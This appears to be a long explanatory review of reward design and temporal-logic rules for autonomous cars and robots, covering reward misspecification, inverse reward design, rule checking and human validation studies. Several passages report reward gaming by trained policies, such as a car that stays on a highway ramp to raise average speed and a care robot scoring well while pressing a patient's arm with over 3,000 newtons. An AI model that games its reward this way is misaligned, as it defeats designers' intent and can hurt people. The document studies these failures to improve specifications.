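Reward functions can be wrong in different ways that need different fixes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish three errors and illustrate them with simulated traffic, where the real goal is short commutes with little acceleration.

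A reward can contain the right quantities but weight them wrongly. If it penalises acceleration too little, for example, cars will burn more fuel than people want in order to arrive slightly sooner. Choosing the right weights requires an exchange rate between quantities such as minutes, fuel and injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of progress were worth one dollar, a death would cancel out 11.6 million kilometres of driving, whereas a crash in the toy reward cancels out 100 metres. Other researchers avoid exchange rates by ranking the rules.

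A reward based on the wrong concept measures something that only resembles the goal. In a simulation where a self-driving car joins a highway, Pan and colleagues rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because merging would have slowed the other cars. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 m/s and would slow to 27 m/s to let an eleventh in. The average speed of all eleven is 27 m/s if the car merges and 300/11, or about 27.3 m/s, if it stays on the ramp, so the reward favours staying even though the car's passengers never reach their destination.

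Even measuring progress as a share of the route is questionable. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway with one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Both make the same average progress, but most passengers would surely prefer the taxi that cancels.

A reward has the wrong scope when it measures the right thing in too few places or for too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may reward a traffic system for pushing congestion into side streets.

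Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulations: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game. Five led to worse results on the real goal. Wrong weights did so in one of four cases, wrong concepts in three of four, and wrong scope in the only case tested. The sample is too small to prove much, but it suggests that by mostly adjusting weights during trial and error, designers may miss the worst errors.

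In four of the five harmful cases, the behaviour changed abruptly when the network grew, as it did on the highway ramp. An engineer who tests a reward with a small network and then trains a large one may therefore get no warning of the change.

### The written reward as evidence

If designers often write the wrong reward, a robot might do better not to take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that produced good behaviour in the environments used for testing. The written reward may therefore be weak evidence of what the designer wants in conditions the tests didn't include.

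Let w* be the weights of the intended reward, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and M̃ the training environment. A trajectory ξ has features φ(ξ), such as distance driven and number of crashes, and its intended score is w*·φ(ξ). The likelihood of the written reward is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

where E is the average over the trajectories that a robot following w̃ would produce in M̃. In words, a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training scores well on what the designer really wants. The number β expresses how competent the designer is. Suppose there are only two rewards to choose from, and the behaviour they produce has intended scores of 3 and 1. With β = 1, the designer picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, which is the same formula as for comparisons between trajectories. With β = 0, the choice is a coin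 toss.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each intended reward:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*).

Suppose a designer tested a car only on dry roads and wrote a reward that does not mention ice. The designer might have intended to give ice no weight or to penalise it heavily. On dry roads, both intentions score every trajectory identically, so the written reward gives the car no evidence about which was meant, and the car should not conclude that ice is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning. In their grid world, the designer forgot to include lava in the reward. Their robot went around the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally drove straight through it.

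The calculation takes a lot of computing power because the likelihood has to account for every reward the designer might have written and the behaviour each would have produced. The researchers approximate it, for instance by sampling a limited number of rewards. Caution also has a drawback, because a car on a public road meets something new every day, and one that avoids everything its designer did not test could block traffic.

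### Choosing tests that expose a flaw

Engineers can use the car's uncertainty about the intended reward to decide what to test next, rather than leaving the car to cope with it on the road. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) start from the same likelihood and keep a set of rewards the designer might have intended, given what the designer has written so far. Their program searches a large collection of simulated traffic scenes for the one where the designer's response should reduce the uncertainty most. The designer sees how the car behaves in that scene and revises the reward, and the program updates its estimate and proposes another scene.

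To test the method, He and Dragan used a simplified task in which a car has to reach the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and closeness to other vehicles. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution had ten minutes to learn the features, then designed rewards over four rounds. The researchers compared the program's scenes with random ones and with scenes that looked difficult because cars and obstacles were close by. There was no correct reward for comparison, so the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping.

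Rewards designed with the program's scenes led to the fewest violations on average in scenes held back for the final test. The crowded scenes were less useful than they looked, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with the problems they posed. In one revealing scene, the current reward led to a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In other scenes, the car narrowly avoided a collision. The experts rated this as bad driving, but it broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations alone would have missed those scenes.

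The program needs a simulator that can generate realistic scenes, and it can propose only scenes in its collection. It also has to plan a drive for every candidate reward in every candidate scene. That was feasible in this small task, but He and Dragan consider training a policy from scratch each time intractable.

### Checking a reward against people's rankings

Researchers have since looked for ways to check a reward before training anything. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. Over a set of comparisons, let P be the number of pairs that the reward orders as the person did and Q the number it orders the opposite way. Then

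coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs tied only under the reward and Y those tied only in the person's judgement. Without ties this is (P − Q)/(P + Q), so a reward that gets 12 of 15 pairs right scores 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. All of them saw how their weights scored 15 pairs of trajectories, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, updated after every change. Policies trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain. The six also reported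 about 30% less mental workload, but the work was still laborious, with an average of 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it.

The researchers therefore developed a smooth version of the coefficient that lets an algorithm learn the weights directly from people's preferences. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they used it to train an aggressive and a timid driver from 118 comparisons. For the aggressive driver, the algorithm reduced the collision penalty almost to zero. For the timid driver, it raised the penalty from the default of 0.5 to 2.4, and the driver had fewer collisions. The learned reward matched the preferences in both cases, so its safety depended on whose preferences the algorithm learned from.

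A high coefficient does not show that a reward tolerates an acceptable amount of risk, either. The intersection reward described earlier ranks success above waiting and waiting above a crash, so its coefficient on those three drives is 1. Yet under that reward, turning has the same expected reward as waiting when one turn in six ends in a crash. The crash-tolerance check is still needed because it depends on the distances between the scores, not just their order.

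### Language models as reward designers

By 2026 much of the trial and error no longer required a person. In systems such as Eureka, a language model writes several rewards as code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one using a report on the training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares six such methods on simulated robots, though not on cars. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight rewards produced policies with success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

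The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. These were simple measures, such as keeping the best version of a policy from its training run and giving the language model a summary of the feedback. Each further round of revision helped less, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the weights in an existing sum, much as the driving researchers had done by hand.

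Two of the researchers then watched recordings and rated whether each robot had completed its task and whether it had moved naturally. Their ratings of success correlated fairly well with the benchmark scores on tabletop tasks (0.78), but only weakly on tasks with humanoid robots (0.26). Nine humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the benchmark rewards were at fault, the researchers programmed one robot to hop backwards and another to rock on the spot, and both scored about as well as the nine policies.

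In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Such forces may not be visible in video, so the researchers recommend that any model judging from video also receive the measurements on which success depends.

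## Regulators write rules in temporal logic and designers retrain

The engineers who wrote rewards for driving usually also decided when the car drove well enough. *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Maryland, separates these jobs. Regulators write the rules and score the robot, and designers change the reward and retrain the robot. The method treats the trained policy as a black box, so regulators need recordings of what the robot did but never have to see the neural network or the reward.

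### How the regulators score a robot

The regulators translate plain-language rules into STL by hand. They then collect 100 simulated runs of the trained policy, few enough for their checking software to handle. For each rule, the software calculates the robustness of every run. The regulators give the designers the share of runs that passed and two scores that summarise the robustness values. The designers revise the reward and retrain the policy, and the regulators score 100 new runs.

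If ρ₁ to ρ₁₀₀ are the robustness values of the 100 runs on one rule, the two scores are

total = ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ₁₀₀

worst case = min(ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρ₁₀₀).

Sanano and colleagues describe the total as a measure of average performance, and dividing it by 100 does give the average. But a few runs that pass by a wide margin can outweigh many that fail by a little, so a positive total does not mean that most runs obeyed the rule. The worst case avoids this problem but depends on a single run.

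### Three rules for a driving game

The first experiment used the racing game Mario Kart. The policy drove one lap of a track without opponents, and its original reward encouraged it to reach checkpoints, keep moving, stay on drivable ground and finish quickly. The regulators wrote three rules.

| Rule | In words | In STL |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | The kart always stays below 900 metres per minute (54 km/h). | G (speed < 900) |
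| Stay on track | Whenever the kart is off the track, it returns within 60 time steps. | G (off track → F[0,60] (on track)) |
| Lap time | The kart finishes a lap within 1,100 time steps. | F[0,1100] (lap finished) |

The arrow means "if … then". After one round of changes to the reward, the policy did better on all three rules.

| Rule | Runs that passed | Total robustness | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
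| Speed limit | 30% → 83% | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
| Stay on track | 8% → 99% | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| Lap time | 86% → 100% | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |

The paper's abstract reports these gains as increases of 177%, 1,138% and 16%. The 1,138% figure is so large mainly because the original policy almost never obeyed the track rule, so the pass rates are more informative.

The robustness scores measure how far each run was from breaking the speed limit, or by how much it broke it. If they are in metres per minute, the fastest of the original runs exceeded the limit by only 12 metres per minute, or about 0.7 km/h. After retraining, the average run's top speed was about 10 metres per minute below the limit, and the 17 runs that still failed exceeded it by at most 10. A regulator might reasonably worry less about those 17 failures than the pass rate suggests.

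### A worst case that stayed at −19

On the track rule, the pass rate rose to 99% but the worst case did not move. The totals suggest why. They are exactly what one would get if every passing run scored 1 and every failing run scored −19:

before: 8 × 1 − 92 × 19 = −1,740

after: 99 × 1 − 1 × 19 = 80.

If that is how the scores work, any failure makes the worst case −19, whether one run fails or 92 do, and whether a kart strays for 61 time steps or never comes back. Unlike a speed limit, which can be exceeded by a little or a lot, this rule has no natural margin to measure, because a kart is either on the track or off it.

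A certifier who saw only the worst case would conclude that retraining had achieved nothing. The pass rate would show the improvement, but the certifier would have to watch the failed run to learn how bad the failure was. Even then, one failure in 100 independent runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7%, at 95% confidence, which few certifiers would accept if leaving the track meant driving onto a pavement.

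The regulators could get a more useful score by subtracting a kart's longest stretch off the track from the 60 time steps allowed. A kart that strayed for 70 steps would score −10, and one that strayed for 300 would score −240. The worst case would then show whether retraining had made the failures less serious as well as less frequent.

The lap-time scores have a different flaw. They fit a pattern of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, but under the paper's definition, a robustness of zero means a run exactly satisfies the rule. A search for only negative scores would have missed the 14 original runs that failed.

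### Speed against lap time

To improve the results, the designers increased the penalty for staying off the track and added another that grew with the kart's excess speed. These changes conflicted with the existing lap-time penalty, which encouraged the kart to go faster. The regulators decided that safety mattered more than a quick lap, so the designers relaxed the lap-time penalty.

All 100 retrained runs still finished within the time limit. Sanano and colleagues do not report lap times, so the kart may have slowed down without exceeding the limit. It may also have saved time by no longer driving across dirt.

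The regulators' decision affected the reward but never became part of the specification. The three formulas don't rank the speed limit above the lap time, so another design team that received only the formulas might settle the conflict the other way. Sanano and colleagues leave methods for weighting or prioritising rules to future work.

### A small robot among obstacles

In the second experiment, a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot3 had to reach randomly chosen points in a simulated 5-by-5-metre arena without hitting obstacles. It moved forward at a constant speed and chose among five turning rates. The designers added a penalty for abrupt changes in turning and increased the penalty for getting close to obstacles.

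| Rule | Runs that passed | Total robustness | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| After turning sharply, begin a gentle stretch of at least 5 time steps within 50 steps. | 9% → 36% | −1.43 → −0.45 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Reach the goal within 800 time steps. | 18% → 54% | −39.6 → −13.87 | −1.65 → −0.88 |
| After coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle, move away within 50 time steps. | 45% → 67% | 2.05 → 10.09 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

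The original total score for the obstacle rule was misleading, because it was positive (2.05) even though 55 of the 100 runs broke the rule. The retrained robot was also far from compliant, since it still broke the rule on sharp turns in 64 runs and failed to reach the goal in time in 46.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new reward. The original policy had trained for only 500 episodes, and the paper describes it as not well trained. The retrained policy had a few hundred more. It reached the goal on time three times as often, although neither change to the reward was about reaching the goal, so the extra training probably explains part of that gain. Training a second copy of the original policy for the same number of extra episodes with the old reward would have tested this.

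They also tried both policies on a physical TurtleBot3 in an enclosure 2.5 metres square, at half the simulated speed. The goal was one metre ahead of the robot and one metre to its left. The original policy often failed to reach it and the retrained one succeeded, but the paper reports neither the number of attempts by each policy nor their STL scores. The physical robot turned more often than the simulated one, which is a concern because one of the three rules was meant to limit turning.

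### The rules stayed the same

Sanano and colleagues say that regulators can adjust the rules between rounds, but in both experiments only the reward changed, and only once. The regulators verified the new policy by scoring it against their original formulas, but nobody validated it by asking people whether the new behaviour was what they wanted.

Validation would probably have changed some of the rules. The track rule lets a kart leave the track for 59 time steps, return for one and leave again, so it could spend about 98% of the lap off the track and still pass. The obstacle rule allows a collision if the robot moves away soon enough afterwards, and the published formula gives the required distance only as "X". None of the six rules mentions a person. Two are time limits for the task, and the rule on sharp turns is meant to reduce wear on the wheels.

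The tests were also narrow. The kart always drove the same empty track, so the runs differed only because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. The designers knew the track and the rules when they revised the reward, so a track they had never seen would have been a harder test. Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work poorly for rules about rare events, which may not occur in any recorded run. They also say that each round takes considerable time and computing power, and that the number of rounds a robot will need is hard to predict.

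### Translating rules with language models

Six rules are few enough to translate by hand, but a traffic code has hundreds of provisions. Language models can now write many formulas correctly, but their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of rule.

Language models do best with instructions in linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL that uses true-or-false statements, such as "the robot is at house 4", instead of measurements. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) compared two large commercial models, each tested once, with 20 smaller models that run on local hardware. It counted translations as correct if they were logically equivalent to the intended formula.

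| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best of 20 small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 33.7% |
| 678 tasks for a robot that visits places and carries objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 57.5% |
| 1,992 sentences with varied and often nested conditions | 74.0% | 73.3% | 38.0% |

Even at 97.2% accuracy, about 17 of the rover commands came out wrong. The rover's tasks include placing an explosive charge and leaving the blast zone before a deadline, so a single wrong formula could be serious.

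Schön and colleagues also built a small translator that can run on the robot itself. For simpler instructions, it answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and assembles the formula from the answers. It translated 95.4% of the rover commands correctly and took just over a second per command on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its formulas are always grammatical but can still have the wrong meaning. On a harder set of requirements, 93.7% of the formulas from the system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) were grammatical but only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so a syntax checker would have accepted most of the wrong ones.

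STL is harder to write because the translator also has to get quantities and units right. For example, a requirement to be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour becomes

F[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89),

in seconds, metres and metres per second. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a small model to hand such conversions to a calculator. When people checked 100 of its translations from English, they judged 53 correct, the same number as for Claude Opus 4.7. On about 200 requirements that people had written without templates, the two scored 54% and 53% in an automatic comparison. Schön and colleagues tested a later version of Claude, but only on LTL, so their results do not show whether it would do better here.

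The commercial models tended to invent operators, convert numbers wrongly or refer to the wrong measurement. The specialised model had more trouble with ambiguous events, where skill in logic can't determine what the regulator meant. For example, "The temperature rises above 80 degrees" can mean that it is above 80 at some point or that it crosses 80 from below. If it starts at 85 and stays there, only the first reading is true.

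The terms in a formula also have to refer to something the robot can detect. According to *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), translation systems scored near-perfectly on earlier benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not test whether systems made this connection. A hospital robot could have a correct formula for keeping out of "the closed ward" and still enter it because nobody had marked the ward on its map.

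### What a traffic law leaves unstated

With legal texts, the translator must first work out when a provision applies. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law and 227 labels for features of a traffic scene. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found about 96% of the labels that applied, but only about 19% of the labels it chose were correct. For instance, it tended to connect traffic lights with intersections even when the provision did not specify one. Training the system to recognise each label separately raised the share of correct choices to 76% and hardly changed the share of applicable labels it found. The system then writes requirements in ordinary language, so someone would still have to turn them into formulas.

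Laws can also be deliberately vague. German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system for checking the decisions of automated vehicles, uses a braking formula to make this precise:

safe distance = v² / (2a) − v_front² / (2a_front) + v × t.

Here v and v_front are the speeds of the two vehicles, a and a_front are their maximum braking rates, and t is the reaction time of the vehicle behind. Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is half a second. The braking terms cancel, and the safe distance is 15 metres. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 26 metres. The law doesn't specify either braking rate. A language model could reproduce the formula, but a regulator would still have to decide which vehicles and road conditions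 to assume.

### Monitored rules for robot arms

Peng and colleagues apply temporal logic to robot arms in ManiGuard, their benchmark for household tasks. They wrote rules for 200 simulated tasks in a version of LTL for runs that end. A program converts each rule into a small state machine, which checks the rule after every simulation step.

In one group of tasks, the robot must close a jar before lifting it. The rule requires the jar to stay on the table until it is closed, and forbids the robot from ever dropping it or knocking it over. While the jar is open and on the table, the monitor waits. If the jar leaves the table while open, the monitor records a violation that the robot cannot later undo. The monitor does not stop the robot, so a run can break a rule and still complete the task.

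Peng and colleagues use a weaker version of "until", which requires only that the jar stay on the table while it is open. This separates failing to complete the task from behaving unsafely. An ordinary "until" would also require the robot to close the jar eventually, so a robot that did nothing would count as unsafe.

The rules still depend on thresholds. A container counts as having spilled only if it loses more than 15% of its liquid, so a robot could pour a tenth of the liquid over the table without it counting as a spill. The rule also requires the container to stay within 15 degrees of upright, which may catch some smaller spills. For dry objects in some tasks, the tilt limit is 45 degrees.

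Peng and colleagues tested four policies that they had fine-tuned on demonstrations of safe behaviour. Each policy broke a rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs. Two policies completed almost the same share of tasks, 32.0% and 31.8%, but one broke a rule in 23.8% of its runs and the other in 17.5%. The share of runs that were both successful and safe ranged from 7.5% to 29.8%.

Fine-tuning also made some policies break rules more often overall, even though they became safer whenever they handled an object. The reason is that

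overall violation rate = share of runs with contact × violation rate in those runs.

Fine-tuning led one policy, SmolVLA, to touch the objects much more often, which raised its overall violation rate from 16.8% to 37.3%. The violation rate in runs with contact better measures how carefully a robot handles objects, but the overall rate also matters when deciding whether to let the robot near breakable things.

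The researchers also tested whether including the rule in the robot's instructions helps, training a separate version of each policy for each wording. On the jar tasks, the best policy avoided violations in 61% of its runs with contact when the instructions left the rule out, 74% when they stated it in plain language and 69% when they gave the formula. On tasks with stacked objects, the same policy did worse with either wording than without the rule. Writing the rule as a formula allowed behaviour to be checked automatically, but including it in the instructions did not reliably make the robot follow it.

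Finally, Peng and colleagues ran three of the policies in four matched settings, 30 times per setting both in simulation and on a physical robot arm. Simulated and physical success rates were strongly correlated (0.91), as were rates of safe success (0.88), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because the monitor needs exact information from the simulator, so a human operator had to judge the physical runs. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat simulated pass rates, such as the 99% for the racing kart, as estimates of how often a physical machine would obey the same rule.

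## Whether people can check a formal rule, in two experiments

A careful reader of the SAFE-SMART obstacle rule might have noticed before the test that it allows collisions. Researchers often recommend temporal logic by arguing that people can read it, unlike the weights of a neural network. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tested this claim. Participants had to validate a given rule, which means judging whether a robot that obeyed it would always do what they wanted, and they were often wrong.

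Before the first experiment, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as understandable to people. Three cited relevant social science, and none had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

### Thirty rounds of capture the flag

The 62 participants in the 2023 experiment judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 pairings of a map with an STL rule and chose among three answers:

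- the rule is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
- the rule is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- the rule is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Participants first learned the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned more for each correct answer, and the best performers could earn a bonus.

On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Half of the rules in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could have expected to get 50%.

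Siu and colleagues showed the rules as raw formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot explain most of the errors. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder either, but all of the rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

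### A tendency to approve

Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue team to lose, and both effects were large. For an auditor, approving a faulty rule is the worse error because it can put a dangerous robot among people, whereas rejecting a sound rule leads to some rewriting.

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. One such plan shows that a rule can lead to a win, but a valid rule has to exclude every losing plan.

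Participants who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who knew most were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. If auditors behave the same way, their supervisors cannot use confidence to decide which approvals to recheck. With only 13 people in the group that knew most, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

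### A rule that looks right

A made-up rule, worded like those in the second experiment, shows how easily a reader can miss a losing plan. A robot starts in column 1, row 5 of a grid, written (1, 5), and moves one square at a time. A red player stands at (5, 5) and the goal is at (9, 5). The robot wins if it reaches the goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of the red player. The rule is:

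EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 10 (Y = 8)
AND EVENTUALLY from time 11 to time 30 (X = 9 AND Y = 5)

Most readers will probably picture a detour. The robot goes up to row 8, passes well above the red player and comes down to the goal, which takes 14 steps and wins. But the rule also allows this path:

| Step | Square | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 8) | The robot reaches row 8, which satisfies the first line. |
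| 5 | (1, 6) | It has come back down to row 6. |
| 9 | (5, 6) | It is right next to the red player and loses. |
| 14 | (9, 5) | If it carried on, it would reach the goal and satisfy the second line. |

The rule requires the robot to visit row 8 but not to stay there while it passes the red player. The missing line is

ALWAYS from time 0 to time 30 (X < 4 OR X > 6 OR Y < 4 OR Y > 6),

which keeps the robot out of the nine squares on and around the red player. With this line added, the visit to row 8 is unnecessary. The new line is easy to get wrong too. If its author writes AND instead of OR, no plan can satisfy it, because a column number cannot be both below 4 and above 6.

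### Asking people to show their work

The 2024 experiment by Hurley and colleagues tested whether people judge rules better if they have to construct examples. It used a simpler game with the same winning conditions as the made-up rule above. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules as either valid or invalid.

Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning trajectories that satisfied the rule before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory that satisfied it before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program checked each trajectory and rejected any that broke the rule. The third group only gave a judgement.

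| Task | Accuracy | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the rule | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Judge and draw, without feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Judge and draw, with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

The accuracy and time figures leave out the people who gave up. Four more participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers analysed their results separately.

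Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although drawing trajectories roughly doubled the time. But only 13 to 15 people were left in each group, too few to measure the effect precisely. A rough 95% interval for the effect of drawing with feedback on accuracy, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. The experiment may therefore have missed a benefit from drawing examples.

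Many participants had trouble drawing trajectories that satisfied the rule. In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories broke it. But when a rule was invalid, participants who judged it wrongly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it than participants who judged it correctly.

The made-up rule suggests why. Someone who believes it is valid can draw detours along rows 7, 8 and 9. All three satisfy the rule and win, but they don't show what happens on the path along row 6. One participant used the better method of imagining that the robot was trying to get tagged.

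The 2024 experiment did not confirm the tendency to approve, since participants were about as accurate on invalid rules as on valid ones. It also found no significant benefit from knowing formal methods, but only seven participants rated their knowledge above 3 out of 5.

### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

Average accuracy in the 2024 experiment was 65%, compared with 45% the year before, but this does not mean that people had become better at the task. Random guessing scores 33% with three answers and 50% with two. One way to adjust for this is to ask how far participants got from guessing towards a perfect score:

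2023: (45 − 33) / (100 − 33) ≈ 0.18

2024: (65 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.30

The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, but the experiments still differ in other ways. In 2023, a participant who correctly judged a rule invalid but gave the wrong reason got no credit, whereas in 2024 that answer would have counted as correct. The second game was simpler because the robot did not have to carry anything home, but its rules were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols. The 2024 average also leaves out people who gave up. Accuracy in both experiments was too low to be acceptable for approving a robot.

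### Mistakes in a related logic

People also make mistakes when they write rules. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people read and write LTL, an older logic related to STL. They began the study after two of them attended a robot-planning talk whose introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience spotted. They first collected common mistakes from 90 students, then tested three more groups.

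| Group | Errors translating LTL into English | Errors translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who thought aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing was harder than reading in all three groups, and the most common error was leaving out an "always". Without it, the delivery robot's rule about going slowly near people applies only to the first moment of the trip. A robot that sets off down an empty corridor satisfies the rule even if it later races past a patient, so verification would report no violations.

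People also misread "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 forgot that the second statement has to come true at some point, and a reader could make the same mistake with the delivery robot's "until" rule. Others wrongly thought that "red until green" requires the red light to go off when the green one comes on. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) still use the two readings as an opening example in *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about these misconceptions. A follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found mistakes even among experts. It included the version of LTL for runs that end, which Peng and colleagues used to monitor robot arms.

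Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a trajectory satisfied a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers, they found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. In one of the three groups, however, people were not right significantly more often than wrong about trajectories that broke the formula. This somewhat supports the idea that people find it harder to spot a violation than to confirm that a rule holds.

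### From a game to an audit

Professional auditors might do much better than these participants, most of whom were members of the public who had only just learned the notation. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research on another specification language, Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Auditors would also know more about hospitals or roads than the participants knew about the game.

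Hurley and colleagues also deliberately made the rules in the 2024 experiment harder to read by writing them in grid coordinates, because a rule such as "always stay more than one square from a red player" would have made the answer too obvious. Many real rules refer directly to what people care about, like the speed limit in SAFE-SMART. The experiments are therefore better evidence about rules that refer to people's concerns indirectly than about a simple speed limit.

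In other respects the game was easier than an audit. The red players stood still, and everyone knew exactly what counted as winning, so a computer could have checked whether each rule guaranteed a win. The researchers needed a precise definition of winning to score the answers, but an auditor who wants a robot to be considerate to patients has no such definition and has to rely on judgement. The rules in the first experiment were also no longer than a paragraph, and Siu told MIT News that those in any real system would be much longer.

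The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of rules. If an auditor judges each rule correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of judging all ten rules in a set correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 65% per rule, it is about 1%.

Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to real audits. The two experiments come from one laboratory and share an author, and nobody seems to have published another test of how well people validate STL rules since 2024. A regulator could test its own staff by including rules with known gaps among those they review. Hurley and colleagues suggest trying lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who are used to looking for cases that meet a requirement but defeat its purpose.

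### Tools that generate examples

Some researchers who build temporal logic tools accept that people misread formulas, and want software to show users what a formula allows. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) describe one such tool, the STL Debugger, in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*. They used it to translate highway scenarios from ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles, into STL. The standard lists 24 such scenarios, including a car that cuts in dangerously. The formulas describe situations that a vehicle should be able to handle, so testers can search recorded traffic for these situations or create them in simulation.

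The STL Debugger can check a trajectory against a formula, calculate its robustness, and generate a trajectory that satisfies the formula. If the generated trajectory is not what the user had in mind, they revise the formula and try again. For example, an early formula for "danger" produced a trajectory in which two cars were too far apart to affect each other. The researchers replaced that formula with one based on braking distance, much like the German safe-distance rule described earlier. The tool can also show what a revision has changed by generating a trajectory that satisfies the old version of a formula but not the new one.

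The use of "until" caused another early problem. In several scenarios, a car keeps its lane until danger arises. If a recording begins with the cars already in danger, it meets this condition immediately, whatever the car does next. Most of the scenario formulas therefore matched some recordings for the wrong reason. The researchers fixed this by requiring each scenario to begin safely.

Even the published formulas are easy to misread. The expression "fasterThan(a, b)" is true when b is faster than a. The researchers use it consistently, but a reader who relied on the name would get the meaning backwards. Given a generated example with two speeds, the reader would see the mistake at once.

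Reimann and colleagues did not test the STL Debugger with other users, so the only evidence that it helps is their own experience. They tested the formulas on recordings of German highways, using seven of the 24 scenarios. The strict version matched 74% of about 32,400 encounters in which danger arose, and a looser version matched 96%. They report no false alarms, but none were possible because the same formula for danger defined both the scenarios and the correct answers. The test could not show whether a driver would have called those encounters dangerous.

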